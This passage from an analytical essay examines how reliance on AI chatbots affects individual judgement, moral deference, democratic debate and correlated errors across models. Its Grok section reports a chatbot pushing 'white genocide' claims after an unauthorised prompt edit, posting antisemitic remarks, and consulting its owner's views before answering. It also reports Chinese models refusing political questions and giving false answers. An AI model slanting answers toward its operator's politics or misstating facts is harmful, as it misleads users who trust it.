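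Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on*, a critique of the study, calculate that such a design would need about 159 participants. They complain that Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses without clearly explaining how they chose them or corrected for running so many. Lower connectivity might reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation, and Stanković and colleagues see no strong evidence that ChatGPT made anyone perform worse. Other scientists gave similar warnings in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* The experiment may show that people engage less while a chatbot writes for them, which is unsurprising, but it can't support a claim of lasting damage.

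Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain, recruited partly through social media, nearly half of whom had doctorates. Those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, which the questionnaire measured partly by asking people to rate themselves. The survey can't show whether using AI made people worse at critical thinking or people who dislike careful thinking use AI more. The paper also gives the correlation as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a different table and did not fix the discrepancy.

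### Knowing what is right without knowing why

People can keep a skill and still not understand what they are working on. Programmers have begun to notice this with AI-written code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes how Storey uses "cognitive debt" to mean the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its own system. The members may all be able to program, and the system may work, but they run into trouble when they have to change it and nobody knows how its parts depend on each other.

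In software, understanding is valuable mainly because circumstances change. Critics of moral deference think that in ethics it matters for another reason as well. Suppose a manager is about to sack an employee by email, and a chatbot tells her to do it in person. She does so only because it told her to. She hasn't grasped that it is right because the man should have a chance to ask questions and to hear the news from somebody who can see how he takes it. If he starts to cry, she won't know what to do, because the chatbot's instruction didn't cover that.

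On this view, acting well means responding to the reasons that make an act right. An instruction can give the verdict without the reasons, so someone who acts only on instruction may do the right thing without acting well. In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang (2026) describes a related argument that Eisikovits and Feldman draw from Aristotle. Practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation calls for, is part of a good human life, and people have it only by exercising it. An AI that took over decisions about hiring or loans would deprive people of that exercise even if its decisions were fairer than theirs. Yang adds that moral perception partly depends on feeling. We see that someone's suffering matters partly because it can pain us.

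The argument shows that something is missing when people defer on moral questions, but not that they should always have trusted themselves. A man who knows that he is vindictive towards his former wife may ask a fair-minded friend how to divide their furniture, and do whatever the friend says. He hasn't worked out the fair division, but he has seen that he is a bad judge of it, which is a moral insight. Advice can also come with reasons, and the manager might have read and understood them. It is less clear whether people use such reasons, since Landes and colleagues found that AI moral advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none.

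Yang himself is hopeful. He argues that future machines that choose their own ethical standards could not bear responsibility, because they would lack the feelings that moral perception needs. People would therefore have to stay involved in moral judgement and could not offload it onto the machines. But people can be responsible for a decision they haven't thought about. Sharma and colleagues found users who systematically left moral judgement to Claude, although nobody supposes that Claude will be held responsible for the results.

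### The case that refusing to defer harms others

The Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* sets out and rejects a case for deferring to AI. According to that case, if an AI judges better than people do, those who insist on their own judgement will make more mistakes, and others may suffer for them. The paper starts from a late-2024 joke about "Claude Boys", high-school students who constantly ask Claude what to do. Hundreds of people online then adopted the label as an identity.

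The essay gives the defender of deference four arguments, all from human weakness:

- People neglect scale. One identifiable victim moves them more than thousands of statistical ones, and they discount the future.
- Their moral intuitions evolved for life in small groups and may be confused about anything larger.
- They fail to coordinate on problems such as climate change and pandemics.
- They fail to satisfy even their own preferences, for instance by drinking more than they mean to.

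From this point of view, refusing to defer looks like "negligence". Suppose a trustee of a health charity, on his own judgement, would fund a programme that saves 100 lives, but an AI with a better record of estimating such effects recommends one that would save 120. If he overrules the AI to develop his own judgement, 20 more people die.

The institute, which supports people building AI for human flourishing, replies that this case treats a good life as a set of outcomes. In its view, a life is a practice of self-authorship that includes choosing, struggling and making mistakes. It also holds that some goods can't be measured on one scale, and that obligations to friends and family lose their character if somebody else's system fulfils them. For example, a son who phones his mother every Sunday because an app has calculated that he should isn't quite fulfilling his obligation to her in the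 way she thinks he is.

These replies work well against the argument from unsatisfied preferences. A man who chooses the wrong career harms mainly himself, and he may reasonably prefer making that mistake to having a machine choose well for him. The replies don't answer the trustee's case, because self-authorship gives a trustee no claim on other people's lives. The argument from coordination also goes well beyond advice. The essay's imagined defender wants "the ability to limit autonomous choice", and someone could follow an AI's advice all his life without wanting it to have that power.

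The essay also finds two inconsistencies in the case for deference. If we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, as the defender says, we can't be confident that maximising expected value is the right rule to give the machine. This objection is fair, but it doesn't help the trustee much, because he hardly needs a theory of the best future to prefer 120 lives to 100. The second objection is stronger. If an AI shapes what people want, their satisfaction with the results is poor evidence that it has served them well.

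### An adviser that is always right

Yang describes a thought experiment from Tsai and Ku, who imagine an AI without bias, hallucination or any other technical fault and ask what worries would remain. Suppose the AI is always right, but its user has relied on it for so long that she can no longer tell why it is right.

Suppose an AI adviser that is never wrong identifies which of two drugs will save a doctor's patient. The doctor should prescribe that drug, because departing from the advice would be a mistake that harms the patient. Like the doctor in Lange's example, she no longer understands why the choice is right, so she can't explain it to the family, and she may find her work less worthwhile. But sparing her those losses would not justify letting a patient die.

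The decision about the care home is harder. The adviser may know how fast the father's illness will progress and whether he would be safe at home. But part of the answer seems to depend on what the daughter values. If she has settled values, the adviser can correctly tell her what follows from them. If her only views about what she owes her father came from the adviser, its advice is bound to fit her values, so the fit no longer shows that the advice is right. Someone who thinks that moral questions have answers independent of anyone's values can reply that the adviser still knows what she owes him. In that case she should follow its advice, and, like the manager, she will do the right thing without seeing why.

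Once the user can no longer recognise a right answer, she also cannot add to her adviser's track record, so she has no way of knowing whether it is still right. A laboratory can examine a polyp and show whether the doctor was right about it, but no similar test exists for a verdict about what a daughter owes her father. The argument for obeying a perfect adviser therefore supports following a tested medical system much more than following a chatbot on moral questions that its user has stopped thinking about. In an emergency, she can still act on the chatbot's advice and make it explain its reasoning afterwards, though this takes some time.

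### Writing, calculators and experts

People had similar worries about earlier tools. Some teachers feared that calculators would ruin arithmetic. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objected to the invention of writing because people would stop using their memories and would seem wise without being so. The king was partly right, since few people today can recite an epic, but hardly anyone thinks we would be better off without writing.

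These precedents are a good reason to stay calm about losing particular skills, but they are less reassuring about judgement. A calculator does only the sums its user gives it. The user has to know whether to multiply or divide, and can catch a misplaced decimal point with a rough estimate. Writing mostly preserves thoughts that somebody has already had. Experts do make judgements for other people, but usually on one subject, and a patient who obeys his doctor still makes up his own mind about his job, his marriage and his vote. He also has to choose the doctor and notice if she is no good.

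Someone who defers to a chatbot on everything has no area left in which to practise judging for himself. He can even ask it whether his doctor is right or whether its own last answer was, and so he loses the judgement he would need to defer sensibly. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' AI habits, raises the same worry, that routine use of AI may weaken the abilities students need to regulate that use. Neither seniority nor experience with AI had reliably made these students responsible users. The paper also describes a possible downward spiral, in which delegation weakens skills and weaker skills lead to more delegation, but the study did not observe it.

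Some advisers covered a wide range of subjects before chatbots did. A village priest might have advised his parishioners on marriage, illness and politics, and a search engine covers as many topics as a chatbot. But a search engine leaves its user more of the work of forming an answer. In the essay experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who used a search engine could quote their own essays about as well as those who used no tool. How much of the thinking the user still does may matter as well as how many subjects the tool covers.

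The danger of a general-purpose tool also depends on whether judgement is one ability or many separate ones. If it is one, a person who lets a chatbot make small decisions, such as planning holidays and meals, could become worse at large ones, such as reaching a verdict as a juror. That would not happen if the abilities are separate. The experiments on mathematics and reading and the studies of colonoscopy don't settle this, because each tested people on the kind of task that the AI had helped them with.

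## What shared reliance on a few systems does to public debate

The daughter's decision about the care home affected one family. An election or a referendum combines the judgements of many people, so it also matters whether they reached them separately. If they all consult the same few chatbots, each may become better informed while the group becomes more likely to get the answer wrong.

### Why a majority needs independent mistakes

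In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is right more than half the time, and one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's, the majority is more reliable than any single voter and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

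Suppose 101 voters decide independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time. On average about 61 vote correctly, ten more than the 51 needed for a majority. The number typically varies by about five from one vote to the next, so it seldom falls more than ten below the average, and the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that 20 of them copy a chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the other voters'. When the chatbot is right, the majority is almost always right too. When it is wrong, the majority is right only if at least 51 of the other 81 voters are, which happens a third of the time. The majority is therefore right about 93 per cent of the time (90 per cent, plus a third of the remaining 10). If 40 voters copy the chatbot, the other 61 almost never outvote them when the chatbot is wrong, so the majority is about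 as reliable as the chatbot.

| Voters copying the chatbot | Accuracy of the average voter | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% |
| 40 | 72% | 90% |

Each follower's accuracy has risen from 60 to 90 per cent, so by the track-record argument each was right to defer. But the group is worse off, and none of them could discover this by checking their own results.

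Deference does not always have this effect. If the chatbot were right 99 per cent of the time, 40 followers would make the majority slightly more reliable than before. The same would happen if the 40 split equally among four chatbots that were each right 90 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently. The majority would then be right more than 99 per cent of the time. In the table, the majority becomes less reliable because many people share one source that is less reliable than the group was without it.

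The starting figure of 98 per cent is also too high because people's mistakes are correlated too, since they read the same newspapers and share prejudices. Suppose one question in ten is misleading, so each voter gets it right only 24 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the other questions. Each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority nearly always gets the misleading questions wrong and is right only about 90 per cent of the time. If 40 voters then copy the chatbot, and it does as well on the misleading questions as on the others, the majority's accuracy falls only slightly, to about 89 per cent.

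The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Voters can be right or wrong about whether a bypass would reduce accidents, but perhaps not about whether their town should spend money on a bypass or a library.

### Whether different chatbots make the same mistakes

If rival companies' chatbots made independent mistakes, competition between them would protect public debate from any one system's errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether models' errors are independent, using 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each event and compared their answers with what happened. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.77 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation. He cites earlier research that puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, and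 concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

This probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro counts the gap between a forecast and the outcome as the error, and part of that gap is luck. Two people who both forecast a 50 per cent chance of heads for every toss of a coin will have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, although neither has made a mistake. The human figure also comes from other research, so human errors on these questions might have been more alike.

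The Metaculus forecasters could lose accuracy by copying the models, because their combined forecast was much better than any model's. Its Brier score (the average squared error, so lower is better) was 0.084, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. Spiro found no sign that the models had influenced the forecasters. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared, the combined forecast moved towards the models' answers no more than a move towards the truth would explain. But he took his second reading of the forecasts only about two months after the launch, and calculates that he had a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he measured. Metaculus also attracts skilled forecasters, who may be less inclined than most people to copy a chatbot.

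In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of luck by using exam questions. They compared 71 models on 14,042 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided. After adjusting for accuracy, sharing a developer raised the rate of matching errors by only about two percentage points, so changing to another company's model does little to make the errors independent.

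Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. Examiners write wrong answers to tempt people, and human candidates would also tend to choose the same ones. The study had no human group for comparison, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. The study still gives some support to Magnus's view that asking a second chatbot adds little.

### Whether AI makes arguments more alike

Shared reliance on a few systems can also keep a group from hearing arguments it would otherwise have considered. This matters even for questions with no single correct answer, because voters can't weigh an argument that nobody raises.

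In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to models from many companies and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between two different models was between 71 and 82 per cent. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that such scores mean little without a suitable comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they score about 70 per cent even when they express different ideas. Nobody had asked people for their metaphors, and comparing time to a river is common. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, since rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of those they collected, but conclude that the evidence doesn't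 settle the matter. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people, on standard tests of creativity, and found the models' answers much more alike than people's.

The most relevant comparison for public debate is in *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which put the questions from 195 New York Times debates to models from five companies. In those debates, 1,039 invited writers had answered questions such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3 per cent were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. On cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but no longer anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar, while others discussed religious purification or how ideas of hygiene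 differ between cultures.

The method partly explains the contrast. Editors who run a debate have good reason to invite people who disagree, so nine neighbours would probably have produced fewer arguments than these nine writers. The researchers also reduced each model's answers to one representative argument, which removed any variety within a model. But someone who asks a chatbot once will probably get something close to that representative argument, and on these questions the choice of company would hardly have mattered.

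When the researchers told the models to make their essays as different as possible, between 45 and 82 per cent of each model's arguments were unique. A typical model still produced only about half of the human writers' arguments. Together, the five models produced 98 per cent of the arguments that several writers shared but only 68 per cent of those that a single writer had made.

These studies compare models with people, but others examine what happens when people write with a model's help. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several of these experiments. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays became more alike when people wrote them with a model trained on human feedback. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from an AI made individual stories better but more similar to one another. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combines six measurements from 1,017 participants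 and finds that AI help reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. The size is uncertain because there are so few measurements, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.40 to 1.33.

AI help may also change what people conclude. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70 per cent more common among people who let the AI write much of the text. The researchers randomly chose who could use the AI, but not how heavily they used it, and people without a firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

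Their second experiment doesn't have this weakness. They asked three companies' models to revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students made small, varied changes, while the models made large changes in much the same direction. Some models changed the meaning even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and a model changed this in its corrected version to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

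The convergence seems to depend on how people use the systems. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who wrote with one model produced more similar ideas than people working alone, but people who had two models did not. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes a modified version of Doshi and Hauser's experiment in which the AI's ideas came from a variety of invented characters. The stories were no more alike than those people wrote alone, but the study had 97 writers, compared with 293 in the original, so it could have missed a modest effect.

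AI can widen a discussion. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), groups without a bot raised an average of 14.7 distinct arguments, and groups with a bot that suggested missing arguments raised roughly 10 per cent more. People who mostly talk to others like themselves might also hear more arguments from a chatbot than from their neighbours. In simulations reported in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral model changed opinion more in like-minded groups than in mixed ones, perhaps because it brought in an outside view. Simulated people may not behave like real ones, however.

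### Giving and answering reasons

Some philosophers think that a democracy's decisions owe their authority partly to how citizens reach them. On this view, much would be wrong if everyone voted as a chatbot advised, even if the chatbot always knew which policy would work best. By the standard of the jury theorem, nothing would be wrong. Mark Coeckelbergh argues that democracy needs citizens with epistemic agency, or control over how they form their political beliefs, and that AI can weaken it. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) draws on a related tradition in which legitimacy requires citizens to justify their choices to one another as free equals.

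Applied to chatbots, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A democratic decision binds people who voted against it.
2. They have good reason to accept it only if the others offered them reasons that they could examine and answer.
3. Someone who holds a view only because a chatbot recommended it has no such reasons to offer.
4. A decision that rests on many views of this kind therefore lacks some of its authority, even if it is correct.

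After a town votes to close its smaller primary school, a mother might ask her neighbour why he voted for the closure. If he says that the school has 30 pupils and a leaking roof, she can reply that a new estate will bring more children. She can't respond in this way if he says only that his chatbot recommended it, because he hasn't given her an argument to answer.

The third step is questionable, because the neighbour may have read about the roof in the chatbot's answer and adopted it as his own reason. Voters have also long taken their opinions and their reasons from parties, unions and newspapers. If that never took away the authority of elections, it is hard to see why relying on a chatbot in the same way would.

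Unlike chatbots, parties and newspapers make their case in public, where opponents can attack it and a party that argues badly may lose votes. The mother can't answer the reasons a chatbot gives her neighbour unless the neighbour repeats them. Private conversations with a chatbot may still affect public debate. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 83 people in which talking to an opinionated chatbot changed both their positions and how they then talked with each other. The argument is therefore strongest against voters who can't give or defend reasons of their own. It is weak against someone who uses a chatbot to prepare for a public meeting and then listens to the replies.

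In *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, Wihbey (2024) worries that models learn from what people said in the past, whereas democracy often depends on tacit knowledge and on preferences that nobody has yet expressed. For example, residents may find out what they want from a park only by arguing about it, and a chatbot can't find those opinions before they form, even if it can search the web.

Wihbey also fears a loop in which AI shapes what people believe and then learns from what they say. In an interview (Hendrix, 2024, in *AI and Epistemic Risk*), he imagines an AI-run newspaper in a town that has lost its reporters. Its coverage emphasises certain school board issues, residents turn up angry at the next meeting, and the newspaper reports their anger as news. Human editors can start the same loop, and Wihbey admits that journalism was never perfect. Part of his scenario is already happening.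 According to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), developers increasingly train new models on text written by older ones.

### Officials who consult chatbots

Officials have a stronger duty than voters to give reasons, because they decide for other people. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson's spokesman replied that no sensitive information went into the chatbots and that the prime minister used them only for a rough idea.

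On Kristersson's own account, this case is fairly harmless. Prime ministers have always had unelected advisers, and he still had to defend his decisions in parliament. Asking for the opposite view helps find objections. It would become a problem if he adopted a chatbot's conclusion and then looked for reasons to give the public, because those would not be his real reasons and voters would find that hard to detect. Another concern, which follows from the jury theorem, is that ministers, their opponents and the journalists who question them may all be getting their second opinion from the same system.

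Albania went further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. Diella had begun that year as an assistant on the government's website. Rama promised that tenders would become completely free of corruption, and said that decisions about them would pass to Diella step by step. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The president's decree made Rama himself legally responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

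Procurement decisions are good candidates for automation because much of the work is comparing bids against published criteria, and software doesn't take bribes. But a company that loses a contract is entitled to know why and to appeal, and it can't get a proper answer if the system can't explain its ranking. Automation also leaves discretion with the people who write the criteria and maintain the software. In December 2025 the director and deputy director of the state agency that had developed Diella were put under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations aren't evidence that Diella chose wrongly, but they show why a minister that can't be bribed would not be enough to prevent corruption.

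### AI as a mediator

Some researchers think AI could help citizens reason together. Furlanis and Cerovac (2025), in *Human-AI Political Symbiosis*, accept that over-reliance on AI threatens the abilities voters need, but doubt that education and regulation can keep up. They want AI that strengthens those abilities. Their proposal is philosophical, and they report no trial of it.

The best-known experiments tested the "Habermas Machine", a system that researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues published the results in 2024, after trials with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. The system drafts several statements that the whole group might accept, predicts how each member would rank them, and puts forward the one with the best predicted ranking overall. Members criticise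 the statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) offers two possible explanations for these results without disputing them. People may have taken in one another's reasons, or the machine may have produced wording that nobody minded. Participants could have ranked a statement highly in either case, and they never talked to each other directly. The groups did move closer together, which is some evidence that they engaged with one another's reasons, but people can also move towards a well-written statement without understanding their opponents any better.

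He also reports a test of how well language models deliberate among themselves. In each of 1,980 runs, five models answered a survey on a question that a real citizens' assembly had considered, and in two-thirds of the runs they discussed it before answering again. Their discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the models' starting positions were only about a third as far apart as the citizens' (6.5 against 18.8 on the study's scale). Mixing models from different companies raised the models' figure to only about 9.5.

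The study used the Deliberative Reason Index to test whether discussion improved participants' reasoning. Each participant rates a list of considerations and ranks a list of policies. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings. The index is one minus twice the average difference between these two correlations across all pairs. A group scores well if people who weigh the considerations alike also favour the same policies, even when the group as a whole disagrees sharply. Human assemblies gained 0.099 on average. The models gained 0.029 when told explicitly how to deliberate. They did best on a practical question about a bridge and got worse on ethical ones such as begging.

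These results are strong evidence against replacing citizens with simulated ones. They are much weaker evidence about AI mediators, because no people took part in the models' discussions. Flechtner himself accepts that models can be useful tools for human deliberation.

Enríquez and colleagues propose using AI to help large numbers of people deliberate. Citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members because they need venues, facilitators and pay. AI could prompt people to reflect on their views, group and summarise thousands of contributions, and keep discussions civil, at little extra cost per participant. The researchers would leave judgements and conclusions to the participants, so they favour systems that find agreement in what people have already written over systems like the Habermas Machine, which write the agreement for them.

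Some of the parts have worked in trials. Enríquez and colleagues cite one in which an AI suggested more considerate wording to people arguing about politics, which improved their conversations without changing their views on policy. They concede that such successes came in carefully designed settings and don't show that the whole would work reliably elsewhere.

Summarising is the hardest part to get right. Enríquez and colleagues cite research finding that AI summaries systematically under-represent minority views and change with the order in which the model receives the contributions. The same under-representation occurred on a small scale in the New York Times debates, where the models most often missed arguments that only one writer had made. Participants in a discussion among 10,000 people can't read every contribution to see what the summary left out, so they would have to trust whoever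 chose the model and wrote its instructions.

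## Who can shape what a trusted chatbot says

In May 2025, a user of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, how many times the television company HBO had changed its name. Grok answered briefly, then wrote about "white genocide" in South Africa, SpaceDaily reported. Grok's maker, xAI, later said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without permission. That one edit changed what Grok told people about a political subject, including people who had asked about something else.

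A chatbot's answers can have a slant, or systematic tilt towards one side of a disputed question. The slant can come from the chatbot's instructions, the text the model learns from, its post-training, the web pages it retrieves or the questions it refuses.

### Where a slant can enter

| Point of influence | Who controls it | How soon a change takes effect | What users see | What outsiders can examine |
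|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, and anyone who publishes text in bulk | When the developer trains a new model, often months later | Nothing | Public datasets, and phrases that a model has memorised |
| Post-training | The developer | When the developer next updates the model | Nothing | Differences in behaviour between models or versions |
| System prompt | The company that runs the chatbot | Within minutes | Usually nothing | The text, if the company publishes it |
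| Retrieved sources | The company that runs the search, and website owners | Once the search engine has found a page | Links, if the chatbot gives any | The linked pages |
| Refusals | The developer or the company that runs the chatbot, sometimes under legal orders | Within minutes for a separate filter, later if the model has to be retrained | Open refusals, but not quiet omissions | Refusal rates across models and languages |

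A company can quickly add or delete a line in a system prompt, but training data is much harder to correct. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the effect of particular training text without damaging the model.

Some slants are easier to notice than others. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. Anyone who knew a little history could see what was wrong with them. A reader would notice a slant in a paragraph about tax policy only if they knew which arguments were missing.

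Several companies may share control over one answer. A bank might write the system prompt for the chatbot on its website, while another company trained the model and a third runs the search. The bank could then pass on a slant it did not choose. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, evaded politically charged questions in more than one language. Models distilled from R1 (trained on its output) did the same.

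### Asking Grok to settle an argument

Users of X can tag Grok under a post, and it replies in public, usually within seconds. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok or Perplexity, a rival chatbot, to check a post between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two chatbots. "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, according to Indicator.

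Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sorted 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025 by purpose. In 18 per cent of them the user wanted to verify something, and in another 12.5 per cent the user was debating, for instance by asking Grok who was right. About 38 per cent concerned politics. More than three-quarters of the users called on Grok only once, and its replies typically reached small audiences. If Grok had a slant, it would therefore spread through many answers, each seen by few people.

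In ordinary use, Grok seems to have judged posts about as reliably as a professional fact-checker. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that Renault and colleagues hired three fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok 3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9 per cent of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3 per cent of the time. This is good evidence against a large slant on the posts they rated, but it can't rule out a slant on a few subjects, because a handful of bad answers would barely change the overall rate of agreement.

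Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4 per cent of the posts true, so it didn't simply dismiss whatever people doubted. Only 30 per cent of its answers named a source or gave a link. About 60 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Most users therefore couldn't tell from the answer which sources Grok had relied on.

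### Changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, X users discovered that somebody had manipulated Grok so that it would not name Elon Musk, who owns xAI, when asked who spreads misinformation. PolitiFact recounts both this episode and Grok's "white genocide" replies in May. All Global News' *XAI on Grok's White Genocide Claims* describes the change behind those replies as the second unauthorised alteration that xAI had publicly acknowledged.

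The May replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then announced that a change to Grok's prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Newsday (2025) reported that an employee made the change. According to BetaNews' *Elon Musk's xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*, the change bypassed the usual code review.

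xAI admitted that an employee had instructed Grok to give a particular political answer, but we don't know the employee's motive. Musk had previously accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", but nothing in xAI's statement establishes that the employee was following his wishes or trying to please him. When a user asked, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to discuss the alleged genocide. Without xAI's admission, this reply would have been weak evidence, since chatbots can invent explanations of their own behaviour.

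Over the July holiday weekend, xAI deliberately changed Grok's instructions. Musk had accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media". Fortune (2025) reported that the new instructions were to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them.

The New York Times tested how Grok's answers changed as xAI updated its instructions. By 11 July, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, according to The Decoder's summary of the test. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. This is the clearest case of a company deliberately shifting a chatbot's politics, but it also shows that a system prompt can only partly override what a model learned in training.

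The same week, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend politically correct people. If that is right, xAI meant to make Grok blunter but did not intend these posts.

Chatbots also get political facts wrong without anybody tampering with them. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, fake and recycled footage flooded X, and users turned to Grok to check claims. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that Grok had trouble checking them. Such mistakes are evidence of a slant only if they repeatedly favour one side.

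### Grok's searches for its owner's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, in July 2025. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes paying for a subscription and asking it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, in one word. Before replying, it searched X for what Musk had posted on the subject. The data scientist Jeremy Howard had already found that 54 of the 64 citations in one of Grok's answers about the conflict concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Other people saw similar searches when they asked about abortion and immigration, but not when they asked about the best type of mango.

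These searches are well documented, because Grok displayed them and several people repeated the test. Their cause is less certain. The system prompt did not tell Grok to consult Musk. Perhaps Grok, when pressed for its own opinion, identified itself as xAI's product and looked up what xAI's owner thought. In that case nobody ordered the searches, but they still gave Musk's opinions an influence that no other X user's had. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI said this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised to fix the underlying model. The company later said the searches had stopped.

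After the May episode, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. Anthropic also publishes Claude's, but few other large companies did so at the time, according to TechYes. A reader of Grok's published prompt could not have predicted the searches for Musk's views. The published history was also incomplete, as Willison found that it did not include the line xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts.

### China's rules for generative AI

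Governments can influence chatbots' answers by telling companies what their models may produce. In 2023 China issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. According to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the measures require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Companies must use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration.

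By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS. The regulator also checks companies after launch. From April to July 2025, it ran a campaign against abuses of AI. It reported that one company had adopted stricter rules for collecting web data and that others had improved their filters for politically sensitive material.

Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the five American models refused more than 3 per cent.

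Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. Two of the other Chinese models did no worse than the American ones. A false answer may do more harm than a refusal, because a user who has never heard of Liu has no reason to look further.

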